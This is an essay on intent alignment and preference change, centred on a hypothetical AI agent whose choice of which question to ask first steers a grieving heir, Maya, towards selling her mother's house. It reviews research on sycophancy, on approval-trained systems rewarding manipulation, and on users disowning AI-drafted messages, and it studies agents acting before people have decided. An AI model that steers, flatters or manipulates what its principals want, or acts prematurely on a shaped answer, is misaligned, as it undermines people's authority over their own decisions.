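Final reward does worst in Bob's case. Even an AI that acts only once will convert him into a conspiracy theorist, because influenced Bob gives the conversion a reward of 100 and natural Bob would give inaction only 10. Under initial reward, an AI gains nothing by making Bob's later self easier to please, but if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI meets him, the AI will keep him that way.

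Optimizing for initial reward can also push people away from their first views. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that serves his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he became.

Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases with two cognitive states, that real-time reward favours changing a person over a long enough period if her new state allows a higher average score than her old one. Making the AI plan less far ahead removes that incentive but can create others. For example, an AI that looks only one step ahead may show a reader clickbait because it doesn't account for the trust it will lose.

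Some of these objectives resemble methods already in use. Under some simplifying assumptions, Carroll and colleagues compare training recommender systems on clicks to the real-time reward objective. They compare the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback to the final reward objective, because people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

### Maya's scores

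Carroll and colleagues' model can represent Maya with some invented numbers, though they don't discuss anyone like her. She ranks none of her options before the agent asks anything, and afterwards her scores for them depend on which question came first.

| | Sell | Let | Leave the house empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the money question | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| After the family question | 3 | 7 | 0 |

An agent that aims for the highest final satisfaction will ask about money first and then sell, which scores 10. Asking about family instead would score at most 7. The agent looks perfectly aligned, since Maya says "sell", it sells, and she is as satisfied as she could be.

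Maya's scores of 10 and 7 can show that the agent found the outcome she would like best only if they are on a common scale. Pettigrew's method also needs one, and Carroll and colleagues point out that philosophers and economists dispute whether a person's different selves share a scale. Talking about money might make Maya give more extreme scores. Even if the comparison is sound, it would show only that selling suits her. The agent would have judged that before she said anything, and then asked the question that got her to agree.

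The initial-reward objective gives no guidance here because Maya starts with no ranking. Modeling her lack of a ranking as a tie would make every outcome count as equally good.

Constrained real-time reward doesn't let an AI influence a person's reward function. Carroll and colleagues say that an AI does this if the function develops differently from how it would have if the AI had done nothing. So if Maya would otherwise still have no view, the AI can't ask her any question that gives her one.

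A myopic agent has no reason to steer Maya, because it ignores the scores that follow when it picks its first question. Afterwards it does as she says. This is close to the original example, in which the agent happened to ask about money. So removing the agent's motive for steering Maya doesn't make her answer independent of the agent.

The ParetoUD objective rules out leaving the house empty but permits either selling or letting it, which seems about right. Selling and letting are each better than leaving it empty whichever question came first, but neither is better than the other in both cases.

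But suppose that Maya would score selling at −5 instead of 3 after the family question. Selling would then be worse than leaving the house empty if the agent asked about family, so letting is the only definite choice that passes. (Tossing a coin between selling and letting would also pass, because the test uses expected scores, which would be 7 after the money question and 1 after the family question.) If the agent asks about money and Maya says "sell", it must not sell, because the preference she would have formed after the family question overrides the one she has.

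This caution may be sensible when a sale is hard to undo, but it protects Maya's interests more than her authority. An agent that found tenants after she had said "sell" would pass the test, because she still scores letting above leaving the house empty. The test also gets stricter as agents become more persuasive. If an agent could talk Maya into hating any of the options, every option would fail in some state she could reach, and the agent would have to leave the house alone.

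### Whether AI systems change what people want

Steering of this kind is a practical danger only if conversations with AI systems change what people want. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side, and both their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards leaned towards that side.

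Work on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter their users, has had more mixed results. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of an AI. One version put accuracy first, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. How often people changed their opinions did not differ significantly between versions. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also had no group that discussed the topics without an AI.

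Naveed and Fain also describe earlier studies that did find effects. In one, sycophantic AI made people in a conflict more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. In another, it made political attitudes more extreme. Maya may be easier to influence than the people in these studies, because they presumably had some opinion before they started and she doesn't.

An AI can also change wants that the conversation isn't about. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans. Most of them discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, while a control group had no AI. By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family.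 They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

These effects are small, but they could matter to Maya. Her sister is the person most likely to mention something the agent left out, and Maya may be less inclined to ring her if the agent is always understanding.

### Approval as a check

People may not notice or mark down an AI that is influencing them badly. When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, whereas those who picked the challenging AI were more likely to praise its objective advice.

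In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people discuss a controversial topic with an AI that argued for one side. People found the AI more trustworthy, competent and persuasive when it shared their opinion. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, the version that put accuracy first was best at keeping correct answers under pressure, but users rated it less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

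So Maya's satisfaction with her agent is weak evidence that it questioned her well. If its developers train it on satisfaction ratings, they may unintentionally teach it to ask whichever questions leave people most pleased with their own answers.

### People who disowned their own messages

All these experiments put people in conversations that researchers had arranged. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Claude is a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers worked. The researchers used Claude models to classify the conversations, so that nobody had to read users' messages, and checked the classifications against human ratings on a separate set.

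They looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really theirs, or act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, which could distort a person's beliefs, made up 0.076% of conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some type. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average.

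In the most relevant cases, users later disowned something they had done. Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. In one group of around 50, people had sent messages that Claude had written or coached them to write, usually to partners, former partners or relatives. Many regretted it at once. The summaries illustrate their reactions with phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", which aren't exact quotations.

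By ordinary standards these people had authorised their messages, because they asked for help, accepted the wording and chose to send it. Their regret supports the view that a person can sincerely approve of something an AI helped her form and soon afterwards not regard it as her own.

It is less clear how strongly this supports that view, because many of the messages went badly, and some recipients blocked or rejected the sender. A man whose girlfriend has just left him over a text has an obvious reason to feel that he didn't really write it, and he might have felt differently if she had replied warmly. But the researchers could detect regret only when users expressed it to Claude in the same conversation, so they probably missed many cases. They found nobody who disowned a value judgement, but they don't take this to show that it never happens.

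None of these studies tests the effect of questions alone, because in each the AI also agreed, argued, advised or drafted text. On Sharma and colleagues' scale of risk to a user's value judgements, the lowest level describes an AI that helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgement. Maya's agent offered only one perspective but imposed no judgement, so it would probably rate near the lowest level.

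A direct test would need people who had a real decision to make and no view about it. An AI would ask them the same neutral questions in different orders and say nothing else. The researchers would compare the participants' choices, then ask them again a few weeks later.

### Adding a duty about how to ask

A defender of intent alignment can accept all of this and still hold that an AI has a duty to follow its principal's intentions, along with a separate duty about how it helps to form them. Mrs. Jones's lawyers had both duties, and when a lawyer advises a client badly, nobody concludes that lawyers needn't do what their clients say.

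The sceptic will ask where this second duty comes from. If it comes from Maya's wants, the agent may have shaped those too.

Christiano would look for it among her wants, since on his definition an aligned AI also tries to clarify her preferences in the way she would like. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call wants about how preferences form *preference-change preferences*. They distinguish these from *meta-preferences*, which are higher-order wants like those Frankfurt described. A smoker who would like to lose his craving through willpower but not through hypnosis has a preference-change preference.

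Maya may never have thought about how an agent should question her, but she probably formed some general views about being influenced long before the conversation. Most people dislike being manoeuvred into a purchase, and would say so even if they had never thought about estate agents. The agent didn't create these views and should respect them, so it would be wrong for it to open with upkeep *in order to* get a sale. But a well-meaning agent can't work out from her dislike of being manoeuvred what to open with instead.

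In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) would derive the duty from the AI's role. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences change over time and between contexts. They conclude that a general-purpose assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant rather than aim to satisfy preferences, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on those standards.

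This is a better answer to the charge of circularity, because the standards are in place before Maya speaks and the agent can't change them by asking her about upkeep. It also fits how we treat human agents, since an estate agent's duties don't depend on whether a particular client has thought about them.

It has a drawback for the defender, though. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to replace the target of intent alignment rather than add a duty to it. On their view, the agent would presumably follow Maya's instructions because good assistants generally do, and the standards for assistants would also determine when it shouldn't. Anyone who wants Maya's word to be the foundation won't like this.

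People also have to agree on the standards, and many will be using AI systems as they do. An AI that many people consult about what a good assistant should do could influence the standards for its own conduct. Still, critics have far more opportunity to object during a public argument over several years than Maya had that afternoon.

Under this reply, the agent should ignore Maya's scores of 10 and 7 when it chooses its questions, and take her answer seriously once she has given it. That stops it from steering her on purpose, but doesn't guarantee that she would have given the same answer to a different question.

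### Wei Dai's objection

The researcher Rohin Shah responded to Christiano's definition by proposing a division of the problem that fits it. First we work out how to build an AI that is trying to do what we want, and then we make it competent enough to succeed. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, objected that this moves some crucial and urgent problems from "alignment" to "competence", which suggests that they matter less. His examples were helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AIs.

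Maya's case helps to show why this dispute is not only about a word. A well-meaning agent that questions her badly would count as aligned but not very competent. That description fits an assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges, but that person will complain and the assistant will learn. Maya won't complain, because the agent's bad questions have left her wanting what she got. This kind of incompetence can therefore remove the evidence of error that incompetence usually produces.

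Dai also worried that aligned AIs could corrupt people's values by accident. Image classifiers make absurd mistakes on pictures altered in just the right way. He suggested that human values might have similar weak points, and that an AI looking for ways to improve our lives could in effect be searching for them. The agent that compares 10 with 7 is doing this on a tiny scale, choosing between only two conversations, both sensible. If an agent could choose from millions, the top-scoring conversation might be bizarre.

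Shah replied that a well-motivated AI would easily realise that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they do. Dai agreed that realising this would be easy, but thought that helping would be much harder. He also said that what counts as reversible depends on what one values. If Maya turns out to care about her mother's garden, letting the house to careless tenants for a year could be as irreversible as selling it.

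Christiano has defended the narrow definition by arguing that the problems it leaves out are much less urgent and probably need different methods. He may well be right about the methods. Training an AI not to deceive its principal seems quite different from finding out how the order of questions affects people who have just lost a parent. His view about urgency is harder to accept now that companies train chatbots on the approval of people they influence, although the low rates that Sharma and colleagues found are a reason not to exaggerate the urgency. The narrow definition does little harm as long as nobody takes "aligned" to mean that people can safely let an AI question them.

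### Whether intent alignment avoids moral philosophy

Intent alignment is appealing partly because engineers don't have to settle what is right. Christiano described it as the problem of getting an AI to *try* to do the right thing, rather than working out what the right thing is. Most requests still don't require settling that question. An assistant can buy oranges without knowing what makes a life good, and Maya's agent doesn't need to decide whether families ought to keep their parents' houses.

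The agent needs some view about which ways of influencing Maya are acceptable, and that is a moral question. The cases of Bob and Diana suggest that no amount of data about people's scores will answer it. Each of the eight objectives, even the cautious ones, implies an answer. An agent that does nothing unless every possible Maya would approve puts avoiding bad influence ahead of helping her with the house. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept this kind of caution or make difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable.

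But answering a moral question doesn't always require moral philosophy. Doctors can follow hospital rules about informed consent without agreeing on why consent matters. Carroll and colleagues themselves point out that people generally help each other acceptably without a theory of how to treat someone whose preferences change. The negotiated standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose could work similarly, although deciding who gets to negotiate is also a moral choice.

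So supporters of intent alignment can keep a weaker version of their claim. They don't have to say what Maya should want, only how an AI may influence what she wants. These two tasks differ less the better an AI is at asking questions, because a rule that lets a skilled AI ask any question would in practice let it decide what she wants.

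## How would an AI have to ask for the answer to count?

Doctors and lawyers can't avoid influencing the people they advise, so their professions have rules about how to do it. An AI agent would need rules detailed enough to tell it what to ask Maya, in what order, and when to stop asking and act. Researchers have proposed several such rules, though most were trying to make AI more helpful and weren't thinking about authority.

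### Interviewing people who already have an answer

The simplest approach treats questions as a way to find out what a person already wants. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) calls its version GATE, for "generative active task elicitation". A language model interviews someone for up to five minutes, choosing each question based on the earlier answers, and then predicts how that person will judge new cases.

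The experiments had 388 participants and three subjects: which online articles people would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. GPT-4 interviewed some participants. Others wrote a description of their preferences or, for the articles, labelled real examples. Open-ended questions led to better predictions than the other methods for articles and email addresses, and did about as well as written descriptions for stealing bread. Participants generally found the interviews no harder than writing, and often easier. Those who wrote about their reading tastes also overrated their descriptions, scoring them on average 5.3 out of 7 for coverage at first but 3.9 after seeing the test articles.

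To check whether the interviews had changed what people wanted, Li and colleagues compared the share of "yes" answers for each test case among people GPT-4 had interviewed with the share among people who had written descriptions. They saw no difference. This is mildly reassuring, but the check could easily miss what happens to Maya. GPT-4 asked different people different questions, so it could have pushed some towards an answer and others away from it without changing the overall share.

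In one interview transcript, another model, Mixtral, learned that a participant loved post-apocalyptic fiction and was still asking about it more than ten turns later. When the participant begged to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked how running might build resilience in an emergency. An agent that fixated on upkeep in the same way would learn a lot about Maya's finances but nothing about her family.

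### Training a model to help people discover what they want

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that people often can't answer a clarifying question because they haven't formed an intention yet. Someone who wants an essay with a "unique tone" may have no idea which tone until she has read one draft that is too intimate and another that is too distant. Their training method, DiscoverLLM, works like this:

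1. A language model takes a finished piece of work, such as a poem, and lists its specific features, for example that it includes a cat.
2. It makes the features gradually vaguer and arranges them in a tree, so that "an animal" leads to "a pet" and then to "a cat".
3. Another model plays a user who at first knows only the vaguest features. She discovers a more specific one when the assistant asks about it or shows it to her, or after enough near misses.
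4. The assistant earns a point for each feature she discovers, and loses up to one point if its reply is too long.

Kim and colleagues used this to train two small models on creative writing, technical writing and drawing. In creative writing, the best version of Qwen3-8B scored 45.2% for discovery after five turns, compared with 39.0% when they only instructed the model to help users discover what they wanted. In technical writing, Llama-3.1-8B's discovery score barely changed with training (49.1% before, 49.0% after), but it used about 11% less text. Instructions alone had made Llama worse because it mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't answer, whereas Qwen offered concrete options.

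They also had 75 people each write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Of those who used DiscoverLLM, 84% rated the interaction at least 7 out of 10, compared with 78% for the original model and 72% for the instructed one. With about 25 people per version, these differences could be due to chance.

Like CoPref, the simulator assumes that the user has a hidden target. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real people may have no direction, and that an assistant may then have more influence over what they come to want. Their scoring system would be risky in that case. In the simulator, the assistant earns points only for wants that are on the tree, but Maya doesn't have a tree. If a developer gave an agent a point whenever a real person became more specific, the agent would earn the same point for "sell" as for "let", and would learn to produce whichever answer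 came faster. User comments wouldn't reveal the problem, because although one participant said that the model "anticipated what I was thinking", people might say the same about a model that had given them the idea.

The results do suggest that, when questioning Maya, the agent should probably show her several options before it develops any one of them in detail. Asking only "What do you want to do with the house?" is little use to someone who doesn't know, though it may sound neutral.

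### Acting before she has decided

In *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water for him, and it floods the room while he sleeps. *Alignment Has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) uses the film to name a failure in which an AI commits to one interpretation of a request that was only an early sign of what the person wanted. The paper describes three forms of this failure, and Maya's afternoon could be an example of each.

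- *Premature execution* means acting before the person has formed her intention. The agent instructed an estate agent within hours of raising the subject.
- *False satisfaction* means that an exchange feels successful but works against the person's longer-term goals. Maya may be relieved that someone has dealt with the house, and stay relieved until the first Christmas without it.
- *Anchoring* means that something the AI produces early on has too much influence on the person's later thinking. Having started with upkeep, Maya may go on to think about her nephews' visits in terms of the heating bill.

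Jo and colleagues want AI systems to slow people down a little when their intentions are still forming. At each turn, a system would decide whether to suggest other ways it could help, ask for missing information, help the person work out her goals, or go ahead. Researchers could measure premature execution by how often people have to revise the AI's output, and anchoring by how closely the final result resembles the AI's first suggestion.

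Maya needs help working out her goals, and Jo and colleagues suggest the system could propose things for her to think about. They say it should choose whatever is most informative or helpful for the least effort, but the question about money and the question about family might do equally well by that measure. Jo and colleagues also recognise that a proper evaluation would have to show how a person would have behaved if the AI had responded differently, which is hard because nobody can have the same conversation twice. They haven't built the system, so it is too early to say how well it would work.

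### Five limits on changing what people want

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, come closest to writing a standard. They build on the dynamic-reward model, in which an AI's actions can change a person's wants, and add limits on which changes are acceptable. They distinguish what the AI does from how it presents information, frames options and asks for input, and they treat the presentation, framing and asking as something designers and institutions control. That would make the people who built Maya's agent responsible for the order of its questions.

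Kanwal and Tran divide a person's preferences into layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and long-term commitments, and values. Their five limits follow.

| Limit | What the AI should avoid | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Setting the layers against each other | How much the layers favour different actions, added up over time |
| Reflective endorsement | A course of events that she rejects afterwards | Her dissatisfaction, judged by the preferences she ends up with |
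| Bounded influence | Changing her preferences too much or too fast | The distance between her expected preferences with this AI and under a comparison policy |
| Epistemic integrity | Making her factual beliefs less accurate | The error in the beliefs that her preferences depend on |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Closing off options while her wants are unclear | How much her own actions affect what happens next |

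Inner coherence doesn't help Maya choose, because her values support both selling the house and letting it. Reflective endorsement doesn't help if she would be content with either choice. Epistemic integrity covers only factual errors. The agent told her nothing false, but if she took its first question as a hint that the house was a financial problem, the question made her beliefs less accurate. The agent could prevent this by telling her that it had to ask one question first and that the order means nothing.

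Bounded influence looks like the limit that should deal with Maya's problem. Kanwal and Tran define the AI's influence at step *t* as

Δ<sub>θ</sub>(*t*) = *d*(E<sub>π</sub>[θ<sub>*t*</sub>], E<sub>π0</sub>[θ<sub>*t*</sub>]),

where θ<sub>*t*</sub> is the person's preference state, π is the AI's policy, π0 is the comparison policy, E is the expected value and *d* is a measure of distance. The influence must stay below one limit at each step and below another when added up over the whole interaction.

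Suppose we score Maya's preference as 1 if she wants to sell and 0 if she wants to let, and compare the AI with a large group of good human advisers, half of whom start with money and half with family. Her expected score with the advisers is 0.5. With an agent that always starts with money, it is 1, which is 0.5 away from the advisers' result, so a strict limit would rule that agent out. But with an agent that tosses a coin to choose its first question, her expected score is also 0.5. That agent's measured influence is zero, even though the toss determines what Maya says. The limit could stop an AI from pushing thousands of heirs towards selling, but it wouldn't protect any one of them from an arbitrary push.

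If the AI is compared with an agent that leaves Maya alone, almost any useful question will count as a large influence. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right comparison depends on the context, and suggest a human tutor as the comparison for education. They leave open how to measure distance and how strict the limits should be, and present the five limits as one possible set.

Empowerment under uncertainty gives Maya's agent the clearest advice, which is to keep both options open while her answer could still go either way. But this advice is about how to act, and doesn't cover how the agent should ask her.

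### What people endorsed after talking to a chatbot

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested a method for turning interviews into statements that people endorse. They recruited a representative sample of 500 Americans and used three deliberately divisive requests for advice, including one about abortion. A chatbot asked each participant what an AI should consider when responding, and turned the answer into a "values card", a short description of what mattered to that person in that situation. Participants then judged which of two cards was wiser for the situation. Their judgements formed a network of values called a moral graph.

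Of the participants, 89.1% felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if other people's values had come out ahead of theirs. Participants also said they finished with a better idea of what was important to them.

Participants might endorse their cards because the chatbot uncovered their values, or because it helped create them. The endorsement figures don't show whether another interviewer would have led the same person to a different card she liked just as much. People in the choice blindness experiments defended answers they hadn't given, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously. It won't trouble someone who thinks endorsement is enough. But these participants were saying what should guide a chatbot's advice, so their approval doesn't show that a similar interview could authorise an AI to sell somebody's house.

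Maya's agent could still borrow two features of the procedure. It could write down what she seems to care about, so that she can review it before approving it. It could also show her what other people care about, which might remind her of something that neither she nor the agent had mentioned.

### The rules that developers publish

AI companies already publish rules for how their models should treat users. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The first version included the defaults "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind", as thezvi reports in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. When OpenAI announced a later revision, it said models should answer politically or culturally sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". The 2025 versions also barred the assistant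 from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, and counted selective emphasis as a possible form of steering.

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, to respect people's right to make decisions that are theirs to make, and to influence their beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. As a rule of thumb, Anthropic adds that if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing her, something has probably gone wrong.

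These rules would clearly forbid an agent from asking about upkeep first to earn its maker a commission, since it could hardly tell Maya that was the reason. They are less help to an agent with no agenda, which would be comfortable telling her that it happened to ask about money first, even though its question would have influenced her just as much. The rule "Don't try to change anyone's mind" also assumes that she has already made up her mind.

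### A test that depends on the stakes

A workable standard would require more of the agent when more depends on the answer. Four things seem to matter most: how much is at stake in the action and whether Maya can undo it, whether the agent or its maker gains from one answer, whether she has seen the alternatives, and whether her answer changes when the agent asks its questions in a different order. The agent should consider the stakes and reversibility first, because they determine how carefully it should check the rest.

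| What the agent might do | Can she undo it? | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Order her a curry | No, but it hardly matters | Her word |
| Insure the house | Yes, cheaply | Her original request to deal with the house |
| Let it for six months | Mostly, once the tenants leave | Her word, after she has seen the alternatives and learned of any commission |
| Sell it | Rarely | The same, plus an answer that stays the same when the conversation starts somewhere else |

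A commission matters because it gives someone a reason to choose whichever order leads to a sale. The agent should at least tell Maya about the commission, as a human agent with a conflict of interest would have to. Better still, the company could have someone with no stake in the result write the questions.

To show Maya the alternatives, the agent could first ask what she would want to think about before deciding, so that her answer isn't a reaction to its own list. But people in experiments by Bond and colleagues left out nearly half of their own objectives, so the agent should then add what she has missed. It should also mention options besides selling and letting, such as lending the house to a relative or waiting until spring to decide.

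Checking for the effect of order is harder, because Maya will remember the first conversation. The agent could talk to her again a few days later, this time starting with the family's use of the house. If she says "sell" again, the order probably didn't cause her answer. But she might only be repeating herself, so the agent should go through the considerations again before asking for her decision.

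The developer could also test the questions in advance on other people who have inherited houses, choosing the order at random. Suppose 70% of those who discuss money first decide to sell, compared with 40% of those who discuss family first. Then the order must have determined the answer for at least 30% of the people tested. The developer still wouldn't know whether the order determined Maya's answer, but it would know that its agent shouldn't rely on a single conversation.

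Simulated people are cheap and can repeat the same conversation as often as needed, but they are probably a poor substitute for human participants here. When Li and colleagues replaced their participants with language models, the results matched the human ones reasonably well for articles and email addresses, but poorly for moral questions. Deciding what to do with a dead mother's house is probably more like the moral questions.

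In the original example, the agent has no commission, and Maya knows that she could sell or let. But a sale would be costly and hard to reverse, and the agent has put the options to her in only one order, so it shouldn't instruct an estate agent that afternoon. It can insure the house, get the roof inspected, and find out the likely sale price and rent, which will be useful whatever she decides.

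### If she says "sell" and then "let"

Suppose Maya says "sell" on Monday after talking about money, and "let" on Thursday after talking about family. The later answer doesn't automatically override the earlier one, the way it would if she had changed her mind about a restaurant booking, because it also came out of one particular conversation. Asking again until two answers match would be worse than following the later one, because she might eventually say whatever made the questions stop.

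The agent should tell her that she leaned towards selling when they began with the bills, and towards letting when they began with her nephews. She may not have realised this, and it is relevant to her decision. The agent could put her own reasons from both days on one page. Then it should ask what she wants to do, knowing this.

She might say that the bills really are what keeps her awake, and that Thursday's talk made her sentimental. This answer is also constructed, and the agent's summary helped to produce it. But she has now considered both sets of reasons and knows how the order affected her, so the agent can reasonably go ahead with the sale. It isn't clear what further questioning would add.

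She might also say that either selling or letting would be fine. The agent should take this seriously, because she may have no preference. If she then tells it to pick, it has her permission to do either. It should tell her which it has chosen and why before it does anything she can't reverse, but it shouldn't record its choice as her preference.

If she is torn and finds the decision upsetting, the agent can suggest that she talk to her sister, and agree a date with her to come back to it. Until then, it should keep the house dry and insured. It should also tell her how much waiting costs, which is about £115 a week if the house costs £6,000 a year to keep up.

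### Too many questions

People hire agents to save themselves trouble, and an agent that kept asking Maya about the house while she was grieving could be worse than no agent. In Kim and colleagues' study, some participants who used the instructed model complained that it "wasted time" before starting the task.

Current models, however, may be more likely to ask too little. In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on tasks that required discovering a simulated user's preferences. The models could use up to five turns but asked only 1.42 questions on average. More questions wouldn't automatically help, since the models often failed to ask about what mattered to the user, and in 29.0% of cases their personalised answers suited the user's preferences less well than a generic answer did.

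The graded test limits the burden by reserving the second conversation for decisions that are both important and hard to reverse. Emptying and disposing of a house might involve a hundred small decisions, such as what to do with the curtains or the gas contract, and perhaps two or three large ones. An agent that asked Maya less about the small decisions could spend more time discussing the sale with her without taking up more of her day.

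### No order is neutral

The second conversation also has to start somewhere, as does the page that summarises both, so the procedure can't be neutral, but it can still be fair. Some American states rotate the order of candidates' names on ballot papers. Every ballot still has somebody at the top, but no candidate gets the advantage everywhere. If an agent varied its first question in the same way, its maker couldn't use the order to push thousands of owners towards selling. Rotation doesn't help any single owner, which is why Maya also needs the second conversation.

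The graded test is itself biased towards choices that are easier to reverse. Letting is easier to reverse than selling, so "let" has to meet a lower standard. If Maya says "let" on Monday, the agent finds tenants. If she says "sell", it asks her again on Thursday, when she may say "let". She becomes a landlord if she says "let" in either conversation, but sells only if she says "sell" in both. A lawyer can steer a client in the same way by reopening only the decisions the lawyer dislikes. The agent can avoid this bias by deciding, before it hears any answer, to hold every answer to the standard required for the most serious possible outcome. Maya's choice would then need two conversations, whichever answer she gave first.

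Some influence will remain, because somebody has to choose the considerations and options on the list. But it is much easier for Maya to object to a list she can see than to the effect of a question she has already answered.

### Waiting after a clear answer

Maya is a competent adult, the house is hers, and she said "sell". An agent that does nothing for three days because it doubts she has thought hard enough seems to treat her like a child.

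It matters that the agent is delaying the principal and not overriding her. Buyers in Britain usually have 14 days to cancel an online purchase, and nobody takes this to mean that they are incompetent. The agent can also get her agreement to the delay in advance. If it says at the start that it will talk to her twice before doing anything she can't undo, and she accepts, it is following her instructions when it waits.

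The delay can often come at a point where it does little harm. In England, neither the seller nor the buyer has to go through with a sale until they exchange contracts, usually weeks after the seller has accepted an offer. If Maya is in a hurry, the agent could put the house on the market on Monday and have the second conversation before the exchange. This is better than losing a good buyer, but it is riskier than waiting at the start, because she may owe the estate agent a fee if she withdraws, and by then she may have got used to the idea of selling.

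The charge of paternalism would be fair if Maya couldn't opt out. She may have private reasons for wanting the matter finished, and she doesn't have to explain them to the agent. If she says on Monday that she has decided and doesn't want to discuss it again, the agent should tell her once, in a sentence or two, that she might have answered differently if they had discussed her family first. If she still says "sell", it should sell the house.
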